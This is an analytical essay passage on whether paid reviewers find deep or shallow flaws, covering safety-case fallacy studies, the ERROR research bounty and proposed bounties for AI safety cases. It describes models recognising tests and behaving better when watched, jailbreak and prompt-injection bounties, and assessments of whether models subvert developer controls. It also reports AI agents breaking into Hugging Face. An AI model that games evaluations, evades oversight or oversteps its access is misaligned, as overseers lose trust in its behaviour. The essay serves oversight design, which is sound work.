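By the second count, the two reviewers found 15 different fallacies, and capture-recapture gives an estimate of 12 × 4 / 1 = 48 in the whole case. That estimate is very unreliable because it depends on a single shared fallacy, but the small overlap suggests that a third reader would have found others.

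### Structural flaws that a careful reader can find

Of the 45 fallacies, 28 were structural, meaning the evidence was irrelevant to the claim, insufficient to support it, or better suited to a different claim. Another ten involved ambiguous or misleading language, and seven involved something the argument had left out.

The vertical separation case, for example, claimed direct evidence that the design of the flight crews' training was valid, and gave four reasons. Three were only that somebody had specified some aspect of the training, which doesn't show that the design is good. A reader can notice this without knowing how to fly.

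Both reviewers also found what sounds like the most serious omission in the whole-airspace case. The case rested on the claim that the airspace would be safe if each region was safe, or if everyone followed the rules. It left out what happens between regions, such as when a controller hands an aircraft over to a colleague in the next one. A handover could go wrong even if both controllers followed their own region's rules.

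So even reviewers from outside the field sometimes find structural flaws. Greenwell and colleagues picked these three cases from eight because people without expert knowledge could follow them. That choice favours flaws visible in the text, and two of the cases were preliminary, so we shouldn't assume that finished safety cases contain as many.

The high share of structural flaws doesn't show that they outnumber local ones either, because the reviewers were looking for bad reasoning and didn't check the figures against original data. In the *BMJ* trial, the researchers chose the errors in each paper. The mix of flaws in both studies depends on what the researchers planted or looked for, just as the OpenMRS results depended on the testers' instructions.

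Neither reviewer earned a reward for each fallacy found, but they wanted to test whether fallacies were common in safety cases, which gave them some reason to be strict.

### Gaps that aren't on the page

Each of the five remaining omissions was found by only one reviewer. Reviewer A found two in the radioactive waste case, which both reviewers considered the most convincing. A panel of experts had advised on which possible futures to analyse, but the case didn't mention the ones the panel had rejected or explain why. The case also gave no evidence for its claim that uncertainties had been treated cautiously.

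Reviewer A could see that a list of rejected scenarios was missing, but would have needed to know about clay, water and radioactive waste to say that the panel had rejected a real danger. Greenwell and colleagues examined the form of the arguments, not the safety of the systems, so their study can't show how many such hazards the reviewers missed.

Accidents can later reveal some of the flaws that reviewers miss. A failure that the safety case covers may be bad luck, since the case allowed for a small chance of it, but a failure that nobody anticipated means the case had a gap. Greenwell and colleagues propose searching the safety case for the faulty reasoning after such a failure, then warning other engineers about it. They became interested in the subject through this kind of work, including an analysis of an altitude warning system whose failure contributed to a major air accident.

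Like comparing bounty reports with the flaws that attackers exploit, this identifies only the gaps that have already caused trouble.

To help reviewers find fallacies earlier, the team compiled a list of 33 in eight groups, including one for circular reasoning and another for mistakes with statistics. Reviewers can work through the list without a background in logic. It should make familiar fallacies easier to find, much as published reports do for software flaws, but it helps less with finding a hazard that the argument omits. The list includes "omission of key evidence", but reviewers still have to work out what evidence is missing.

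The list also leaves out deliberate deception, which the team assumed doesn't occur in safety arguments. It omits wishful thinking too, since nobody is likely to write that a system must be safe because they want it to be. But wishful thinking could still influence which tests an author runs or which results they include, and that would be hard to detect from the finished argument alone.

We don't know from this study how much the list helps. The team planned controlled trials in which students and engineers, some with the list and some without, would mark the arguments they thought were fallacious.

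### What a logic checker can miss

Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, wanted computers to help review safety arguments because people were doing it by hand, which takes expensive expertise. Computers are well suited to finding errors of formal logic. Greenwell and colleagues left these errors off their list of fallacies partly because engineers can write a purely deductive argument in symbols and have a machine check it.

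But a machine that checks only the logic could approve the whole-airspace argument. We can write it as:

1. Every region is safe.
2. If every region is safe, the whole airspace is safe.
3. Therefore, the whole airspace is safe.

The conclusion follows from the first two lines, so the logic is valid, but the second line is false if handovers between regions can go wrong. The checker would need some knowledge of air traffic to reject it. Writing the argument this way still helps, because it turns a hidden assumption into a sentence that a reviewer can dispute.

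### A bounty for errors in published research

In February 2024, Malte Elson, a psychologist at the University of Bern, and two colleagues launched ERROR, a program modelled on bug bounties. Reviewers check influential papers, mostly in psychology, and earn more when the errors they find are more serious.

According to Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors*, a reviewer gets up to 1,000 Swiss francs for checking a paper and a bonus for any errors, up to 2,500 francs. The largest bonuses are for errors that lead to a major correction or a retraction. The paper's authors get 250 francs for answering questions and supplying data, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

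ERROR therefore combines a grant with a reward, like the shop in our earlier example. Its bonus depends on severity, as in most bug bounties.

Elson's favourite example of the need for such a program is a local error with large consequences. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff published a paper that European governments used to support cutting public debt. Three years later Thomas Herndon, a doctoral student, tried to reproduce its results for a class assignment and found that an important spreadsheet calculation left out 5 of the 20 countries. Correcting this and two other errors weakened the results, though Reinhart and Rogoff maintain that their overall conclusion is sound.

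A journal reviewer who saw only the paper would have had little chance of finding that mistake, but anyone with the spreadsheet could have found it by checking which rows the formula included. The flaw was therefore deep only for reviewers who lacked the spreadsheet.

ERROR gives reviewers this kind of access. The errors it counts include mistakes in code, inaccurate citations and statistical analyses that don't support the conclusions. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, also lists biased conclusions among the errors reviewers should look for. So structural flaws are at least partly within ERROR's scope.

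### The first paid review

In the first review, Russell Poldrack, a psychologist at Stanford, examined a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel of the University of Iowa on experiments that measure how people stop themselves from acting. Poldrack concentrated on the paper's survey of earlier studies. He found a coding mistake in one figure, some studies missing from the survey and some wrongly copied values, none of which changed the paper's results.

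In The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders*, Poldrack said the work was unlike ordinary peer review because he was checking whether Wessel had done what he said he had done, rather than reading to "pick apart problems with the design and the interpretation." In this case at least, a reviewer working for a bonus found local errors and didn't look for structural ones.

ERROR's instructions, the choice of paper and Poldrack's own interests could all have led him to examine the data, so the bonus may have had little to do with it. He also said that he enjoyed this more than ordinary reviewing. We would need other people to review the same paper under different payment rules to know how much the bonus mattered.

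One check wasn't enough to catch every error, even when the errors were local. Poldrack looked at only a tenth of the studies in Wessel's survey, so Wessel had his trainees check all the studies again. They found more mistakes but also introduced some new ones. According to Nature Careers, Wessel later ran a simulation and estimated a 96% chance that his data still contained at least one error. The Transmitter separately reports a 52% chance that Wessel and a trainee made the same mistake and neither caught it.

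We can apply the formula for bug hunters to ERROR. The numbers are invented, apart from the maximum bonus. Suppose a reviewer can spend ten hours comparing copied values with their sources, with a 90% chance of a 200-franc bonus. Alternatively, they can spend 40 hours checking whether the experiment measures what its author claims, with a 10% chance of the maximum bonus of 2,500 francs. The basic fee is the same for both.

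The first search earns 18 francs an hour in bonuses and the second earns 6.25. The bonus for a structural flaw would have to reach 7,200 francs for the two to pay the same.

A structural criticism may also be harder to get accepted. Anyone can settle a dispute about a copied value by looking at the source. In ERROR, a supervisor evaluates each report and the paper's authors can respond, and they may have a reasonable defence of the paper's design. The safety case reviewers withdrew one of the three fallacies that Reviewer A had found in the radioactive waste case, even though they had no authors to argue with. If half of the structural reports were not accepted, the break-even bonus would double to 14,400 francs.

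### One major error in four papers

In July 2025, Elson reported in Gelman's statistics blog post *The ERROR project* that ERROR had published four complete reviews. One of the reviewed papers had a major error that affected a core conclusion. This shows a paid reviewer can find more than typing mistakes, but Elson didn't describe the error in that update, so we can't tell from it whether the error was local or structural.

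Only one of the four papers had such errors, and four papers are too few to estimate how common they are. A 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from under 1% to about 80%. The papers also aren't a random sample, because ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors agree. By August 2024, it had permission for 17 of the 134 papers it had selected. Authors who agree may be more confident in their work or keep better records. Some of the other authors no longer had the data or couldn't share it for legal reasons.

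ERROR was also well behind its plan to publish 100 reviews in four years, a pace that would have produced about 35 by then. Besides willing authors, it needs reviewers with the right technical skills and no conflict of interest. Many of these reviewers are doctoral students or junior researchers, who might damage their careers by criticizing senior people. A bonus of 2,500 francs is small compared with that risk. Critics could have the same worry in a field where a few employers do most of the hiring.

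Elson, Hussey and colleagues explain in *ERЯOR* that ERROR's founders want to learn which types of error occur and how often, and whether paying to find them is worth the cost. Four reviews are too few to answer those questions. The program also has no comparison group of reviewers who get the same data and time but no bonus, so even 100 reviews wouldn't isolate the effect of paying per error.

Ruben Arslan, one of the founders, had earlier asked for corrections to his own work without offering money. He writes in *Bug Bounty Program* that an anonymous form brought in only one report, though it was a good one and led to a published correction. He had received more reports from people his research annoyed. He later offered rewards, but his experience suggests that people who dislike a conclusion will sometimes look for errors without being paid.

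Paying for errors can also give authors a reason to plant them. A reader of Gelman's blog suggested that an author could make a mistake on purpose, tell a friend where to find it and share the bonus. Arslan replied that authors can't nominate their own papers or choose their reviewers. They would also have to wait for the flawed paper to become influential before ERROR would consider it, and would gain only a few thousand francs.

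## Would paid critics of AI safety cases miss the hard gaps, and could payouts prevent it?

ERROR pays people to find mistakes in an argument, but AI developers don't yet do this for their safety cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all run bounties for AI flaws, but none lists flaws in a safety argument among the things it rewards. Without direct evidence of which gaps paid critics find, we can only infer what they would probably do from the rules of existing bounties, the way developers review safety cases, and evidence from software and research papers.

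### What AI developers pay for

OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026. Hunters can earn a reward by showing that an attacker's text can hijack someone else's AI agent and make it leak private information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. Other harmful actions by an agent qualify if the harm is plausible and material. The program also covers leaks of OpenAI's confidential information and ways around its account restrictions.

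OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they open a direct path to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps." This is the published rule that comes closest to covering a safety argument, but most gaps in an argument would fail both conditions. For example, a developer's failure to show that its tests predict behaviour in real use isn't in itself a direct path to harm, and fixing it might take a year of research.

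The public program excludes jailbreaks, which get a model to give answers that its safeguards should block, but OpenAI pays for some of them through private programs. In 2026 OpenAI's program on biological risks raised its reward from $25,000 to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, which works across many questions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for one, compared with $25,000 in the earlier program described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. Anthropic gives the hunters it accepts a set of harmful biological questions and pays according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are.

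Google's bounty program for AI products excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* reports that Google excludes them because it considers a bounty the wrong format for problems with a model's content. Google asks people to report those problems through the product.

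Safety reports accounted for 35% of HackerOne's growth in valid AI reports in the year to June 2025, and security reports accounted for the rest. But the safety reports also concern what a model does rather than the developer's argument that the model is safe. Total rewards for AI reports rose 339%, faster than the number of reports, so the average reward per report rose about 40%.

Many people will attack an AI safeguard even though few of them win anything. In one bounty described in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each, trying to get a guarded model to answer all ten forbidden questions. In another challenge, described in HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams won a total of $55,000, or about $160 per participant. But these participants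 could tell from the model's answers how close they were, while a critic of a safety case may not know after 16 hours whether there is anything to find.

### How developers write and review safety cases

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or release. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares some related promises that developers had made by then. Anthropic, for example, promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them to acceptable levels. The developers' own bodies did most of the reviewing, such as Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, Google DeepMind's safety councils and OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

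Anthropic changed its policy in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, it now plans a Risk Report every three to six months and will "work towards a practice of" seeking public external review. Under that wording, Anthropic could publish a report that no outsider has reviewed.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, sets out a more detailed process. It calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because it doubts it can yet make such a case as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

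*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives the fullest account of the review steps. After the training team writes its safety case, another team member looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissent report. The training team must reply. Senior leaders then review the case, and the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the run. Auditors should get enough access to check the case, and a new problem that might invalidate it should trigger plans to pause all related training.

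OpenAI has since adopted at least part of this. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported in November that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

Whoever writes the dissent report has much the same job as a critic, and better access than any outsider. But they work for OpenAI, whose training run they might stop, and the company has announced no reward for finding a deep gap. They also have to notice what their colleagues left out. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a post on the guidelines, thezvi worries about OpenAI's "enumeration pattern," presumably because a list of known risks can look complete when it isn't.

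Outsiders became involved on November 16, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. They examine parts of the evidence for OpenAI's safety claims, but under terms that OpenAI negotiated separately with each.

None of this is settled practice. Other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate over safety cases for frontier AI as "nascent."

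### Two flaws in one safety case

Suppose a developer wants to show that its new model doesn't pursue goals the developer did not intend. Its argument has three lines:

1. In 3,000 behavioural tests, the model never pursued an unintended goal.
2. The model behaves in real use as it does in tests.
3. Therefore, the model will pursue unintended goals rarely, if ever, in real use.

If the first two lines are true and the tests are a fair sample of real use, the developer can be 95% confident that the model fails less than about 0.1% of the time.

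Now suppose the developer's records contain two failures that are missing from the summary. A critic who has the records can find this local flaw in an afternoon by comparing the two documents. Correcting it raises the upper limit on the failure rate to about 0.21%. That matters, but the developer only has to edit one number and decide whether 0.21% is still low enough.

The bigger problem is that the developer hasn't supported the second line. A model might recognize that it is in a test and behave better than usual. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier work with OpenAI showing that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects how they behave. If our model recognized 90% of the 3,000 tests and always behaved well in those, only the other 300 would be evidence of how it behaves in real use. Even with no failures, the upper limit would then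 be 1%. If it recognized every test, 3,000 successes would set no upper limit.

This structural flaw is partly shallow, because a specialist could point out within minutes that the second line needs support. According to 卜, OpenAI's guidelines already ask staff to track whether models recognize tests. Showing that the assumption fails for this model is harder, because a critic might have to build tests that the model can't tell apart from ordinary work, or compare its behaviour in tests with records of employees using it.

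With invented numbers for both searches, we can apply the pay-per-hour formula for bug hunters.

| | Misreported score | Unproved assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of search | 3 | 150 |
| Chance of finding the flaw | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the developer accepts it | 1 | 0.4 |
| Chance of a duplicate | 0.5 | 0 |
| Reward | $300 | $50,000 |
| Average pay per hour | $40 | $13 |

The developer would have to raise the larger reward to $150,000 for the two searches to pay the same. Even if the developer accepted every valid report of the failed assumption, searching for it would still pay only $33 an hour, and the reward would have to rise to $60,000 to match the other search.

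Even with a $150,000 payout, a critic would have a 96% chance of earning nothing from a search, which would take 15 weeks at ten hours a week. The average would be $40 an hour, but, as in software, such uncertain pay is much less attractive than a steady $40 an hour for checking scores.

### Reasons to expect the same skew

A hunter can usually prove that a software flaw is real by running the attack, but a critic who doubts the second line has to persuade someone. The nearest thing to a working exploit is a counterexample, a situation in which all the evidence would look the same but the conclusion would be false. For instance, a critic could train another model to pass all 3,000 tests and pursue a different goal elsewhere. That would prove that passing the tests isn't enough, but the developer could answer that it trained its own model differently, so a 40% chance of acceptance might be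 too high.

The developer may also decide which criticisms earn a payout. Anthropic decides at its "sole criteria and discretion" whether a jailbreak reveals enough harmful information to earn a reward. That probably causes few serious disputes, since the model's answers can be read directly. Deciding whether tests predict real use leaves far more room for judgement.

The judge also has more to lose when the flaw is in a safety case. A company that accepts a report of an ordinary software flaw usually has to pay the hunter and write a patch. A developer that accepts a fatal gap in its safety case might have to pause several training runs, which could cost far more than the $50,000 reward, so it would have a strong reason to find the critic's evidence inconclusive. Still, OpenAI says it held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model to meet its safety standards, so developers do sometimes act on unwelcome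 evidence, at least when it comes from their own staff.

Confidential access may matter most. Anyone can check whether a published safety case contradicts itself, but testing the second line requires the model, its training history and records of how it behaves in use. If critics get only the published text, they will mostly find flaws in the text, no matter how much the developer pays for other kinds.

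OpenAI's four assessors have much better access than the public would, but it is still limited. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it selects the employees Apollo can speak to. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She argued that interviews with employees matter because they help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

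Employees may also hesitate to help critics. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases program. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI said it fired them for inappropriately sharing information during an outside collaboration. The three have an obvious interest in how people see their dismissal. But whoever is right, an employee who knows of a gap now has some reason to wait for permission before mentioning it to a critic.

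Access doesn't help much without time, either. Two METR employees and a third researcher investigated OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026. Mother Jones reports that they had six days on site in total, and so much material that they had to delegate a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had much worse judgement than human researchers. A critic needs judgement to see when a safety case relies on an assumption more than the evidence justifies.

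### Reasons to expect less of a skew

Unlike a large software product, a safety case is one finite document. Ours might contain 200 test scores, and critics could eventually check them all. In the formula, searching for wrong scores becomes the worse choice once more than about 83% of such reports are duplicates or the chance of finding an error falls below 27%. The developer could reach that point sooner by having a program compare every figure with the records before critics see the case.

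But a developer that follows OpenAI's guidelines would write a new safety case, or revise the old one, for each major training run. Each version brings new figures and possibly new copying errors, so there may always be shallow flaws to find. The reasoning probably changes less. If the second line of our argument appears in the next five safety cases, a critic who shows that it fails has found a flaw in all five, and the developer could reasonably pay more for that than for a flaw in a single case.

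Critics also don't need to discover every key assumption themselves. The developer can write each one out as a line of the argument, as we did above and as a logic checker would require for the European airspace case. It can then ask someone to test the second line instead of hoping a critic will notice it. That leaves only the 150 hours of testing, some of which may be unnecessary if the developer publishes what it has already tried.

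Listing assumptions doesn't reveal hazards that nobody listed. Critics who work from the same list may also agree that few gaps are left, but the capture-recapture example showed that such agreement can mislead when the remaining flaws are hard to find.

Pay per hour may also be a poor guide to what these critics would do. People who can test an AI model for hidden goals probably earn well over $40 an hour already. The reward in our example would have to be $750,000 to match a salary of $200 an hour. Like some of the browser specialists, anyone who does the work for $50,000 probably has other motives, such as curiosity, reputation or worry about what the model might do.

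Secrecy could drive some of them away, though. Anthropic makes its hunters sign a non-disclosure agreement and forbids them to publish even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. These terms matter little to a hunter who wants money, but they remove most of the reason to look for jailbreaks if a researcher wants colleagues to read about the discovery or the public to know about the risk.

An open bounty with a single price list would probably bring in reports of local errors first, much as ERROR's first review did, and then stop producing reports. Critics who run out of wrong scores to report can leave instead of testing assumptions for $13 an hour. A developer could easily mistake the lack of new reports for evidence that the case is sound.

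### Paying more for important claims

The simplest change would be to tie each reward to the importance of the claim the critic attacks. The main evidence that this could work is Google's 2024 increase in bounties, which seems to have drawn bug hunters to more valuable targets for a while, though not necessarily to deeper flaws.

This rule could easily backfire for a safety case, because the misreported score and the unproved assumption both undermine the same central claim. If any flaw in that claim earned $50,000, checking scores would pay about $6,700 an hour, and testing the assumption would still pay $13.

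The developer might instead pay for a flaw's effect on the conclusion. Suppose it offers $5,000 for every tenth of a percentage point that a critic adds to the upper limit on the failure rate. A critic who finds the two missing failures raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.21% and earns about $5,500. A critic who proves that the model recognizes 90% of tests raises it to 1% and earns $45,000. But checking scores would pay about $730 an hour, while testing the assumption would pay $12 an hour. Effect on the conclusion is a kind of severity, so paying for it ignores how long the search takes, just as paying for software flaws by severity score does.

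This matters less if the developer has already checked its own figures, because few easy-to-find, high-paying errors will remain. Claims missing from the case are a harder problem. If nobody considered that a thief might copy the model, the case contains no claim about theft for a critic to challenge, and no payout is set for one. The developer could offer a separate reward for omitted hazards, but it would have to judge each hazard's importance after seeing the report, when it has an interest in rating it low.

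### Paying for time on assigned claims

Apollo's pilot with OpenAI is the closest existing example of outsiders working on assigned claims. Six people will spend four months testing four claims, which thezvi quotes:

- Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's controls.
- Strong tests do not bring out such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
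- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

If the six work full time, they will have about 1,000 hours for each claim. That is more than six times the 150 hours in our example, and about 60 times what the average participant spent on Anthropic's bounty with ten forbidden questions. The pilot had only just begun in November 2026, so we can't yet learn from it whether this much time uncovers deep gaps.

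Evidence from software is mildly encouraging. Assigning people to a subject seems to change what they find, judging by HackerOne's penetration tests and the OpenMRS checklist.

Assigning claims to reviewers also limits their findings to what someone thought to assign. thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. A safety case might say that staff will stop a training run when they get an alert, and all of Apollo's claims could be true even if staff regularly ignored alerts. Gaps can also lie between two assigned claims, like the handovers between regions in the airspace case.

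METR has more freedom in its assignment. Within one large training run, it sets its own priorities and looks for misbehaviour that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this is narrower than the survey METR had proposed. A developer could copy this arrangement and set aside, say, a fifth of each critic's hours for anything outside the assigned claims.

A critic paid by the hour can also work slowly or avoid trouble. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, and both organizations intend to follow this with a longer assessment in 2027. Any assessor that hopes for more work has some reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to. OpenAI's protocols partly address this with conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

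Pay for time can also be combined with rewards, as in the shop's grant for the refund search. Here, a $4,000 grant for the 150 hours would bring average pay to $40 an hour while leaving the reward at $50,000.

### Planting flaws to see what critics miss

Before relying on critics, a developer could test them by adding ten wrong scores and ten unsupported steps to a copy of the safety case and counting how many of each the critics report. The *BMJ* trial tested reviewers this way, but nothing comparable exists for AI safety cases.

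Suppose our critics report eight of the planted scores but only two of the planted steps (20%), along with three unsupported steps that the developer hadn't planted. If they find real unsupported steps at the same rate as planted ones, the case contains about 15 real ones, of which about 12 are still undiscovered. This estimate would be far more useful than a report that three critics had read the case and found three problems.

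The estimate is rough, however, because two successes out of ten are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The case could therefore contain five such gaps or more than 100. Planting more flaws would narrow the range, but it would also make the document so bad that critics might guess some were planted.

Planting a structural flaw should be easier in a safety case than in software, because the developer can delete the paragraph that supports a properly supported step. But as in the *BMJ* trial, planted flaws can't be used to measure how often critics miss problems that nobody has thought of.

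Planted flaws could also help check critics who are paid for their time. If an honest critic has a 30% chance of finding each of ten planted flaws, the chance of finding none is about 3%. A critic who reports none of them probably either didn't read the case carefully or lacks the right skills. The developer would have to keep the altered copy away from the people who decide whether to release the model, and tell critics afterwards which flaws were real.

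### Letting someone else judge

An independent judge would deal with the developer's reluctance to accept an expensive criticism. If this raised the chance of acceptance from 40% to 70%, testing the assumption would pay about $23 an hour. That is still well below $40, so critics would also need a higher reward or a grant.

There is little evidence for this design. Bug hunters often disagree with programs' evaluations, and ERROR already leaves the decision to a supervisor, but nobody has compared independent judges with in-house ones on the same reports. An independent judge might also reject more criticisms than the developer would, because people inside the company may recognize a real problem in a badly written report that an outsider would miss.

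Judges need the same confidential evidence as critics, and few people have the knowledge to weigh it. Many of those who do have worked for a developer or hope to. Much can also depend on the terms of access. Under its agreement with OpenAI, for example, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers and explain how that limits its conclusions.

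A judge could help critics more by ruling earlier. Suppose a critic first spends five hours writing a proposal, such as "I will show that the model recognizes most of these tests, and I will do it this way." The judge then decides whether success would earn the reward, and is as strict as before, approving 40% of proposals. The critic spends the other 145 hours only on approved ones. Each proposal now takes an average of 63 hours instead of 150, and pay rises from $13 to about $32 an hour for the same reward. The judge has to keep the promise even if the result is embarrassing. This works only for gaps that a critic can describe in advance, so it would favour known assumptions over surprises.

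### Paying for an unsupported step

The developer could also pay a smaller reward to a critic who shows that a step lacks support, without requiring proof that the step is false. In our example, a critic might spend 20 hours trying to show that nothing in the case rules out a model that recognizes tests. If the critic has a 50% chance of success, the developer accepts 80% of such reports, and the reward is $2,000, this work pays an average of $40 an hour. The critic can then decide whether to try for the $50,000.

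Developers are already willing to pay for incomplete jailbreaks. OpenAI may pay smaller amounts for partial success in its biology program, and two of the four winning teams in Anthropic's public challenge used several separate jailbreaks rather than a universal one. These examples don't show that partial rewards lead people to harder problems, and a judge can still see a partial jailbreak working.

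The rule would also help with criticisms that don't change the conclusion. Thezvi reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. A bounty that paid only for overturned conclusions would pay nothing for such criticism. But a year later, the same method might support a wrong conclusion in the safety case for a much more dangerous model.

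Almost every step in a safety case lacks complete support, because no finite set of tests can prove how a model will always behave. An AI tool could write "this does not follow" under each line in a few seconds. If the case has 40 steps and the developer pays $2,000 for each objection, the developer could spend $80,000 on objections it already knew about. The maintainers of curl have seen that such reports can take a lot of time even when they are true.

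Requiring a counterexample would exclude the objections with the least substance. The critic would have to describe a plausible way for the conclusion to be false even if the evidence is true. The reviewers of the airspace case, for example, could have described a failed handover. The developer could also publish the weaknesses it already knows about and refuse to pay for those. That would give it a reason to admit them in advance, but it could also avoid paying by making the list vague enough to cover almost anything a critic might find.
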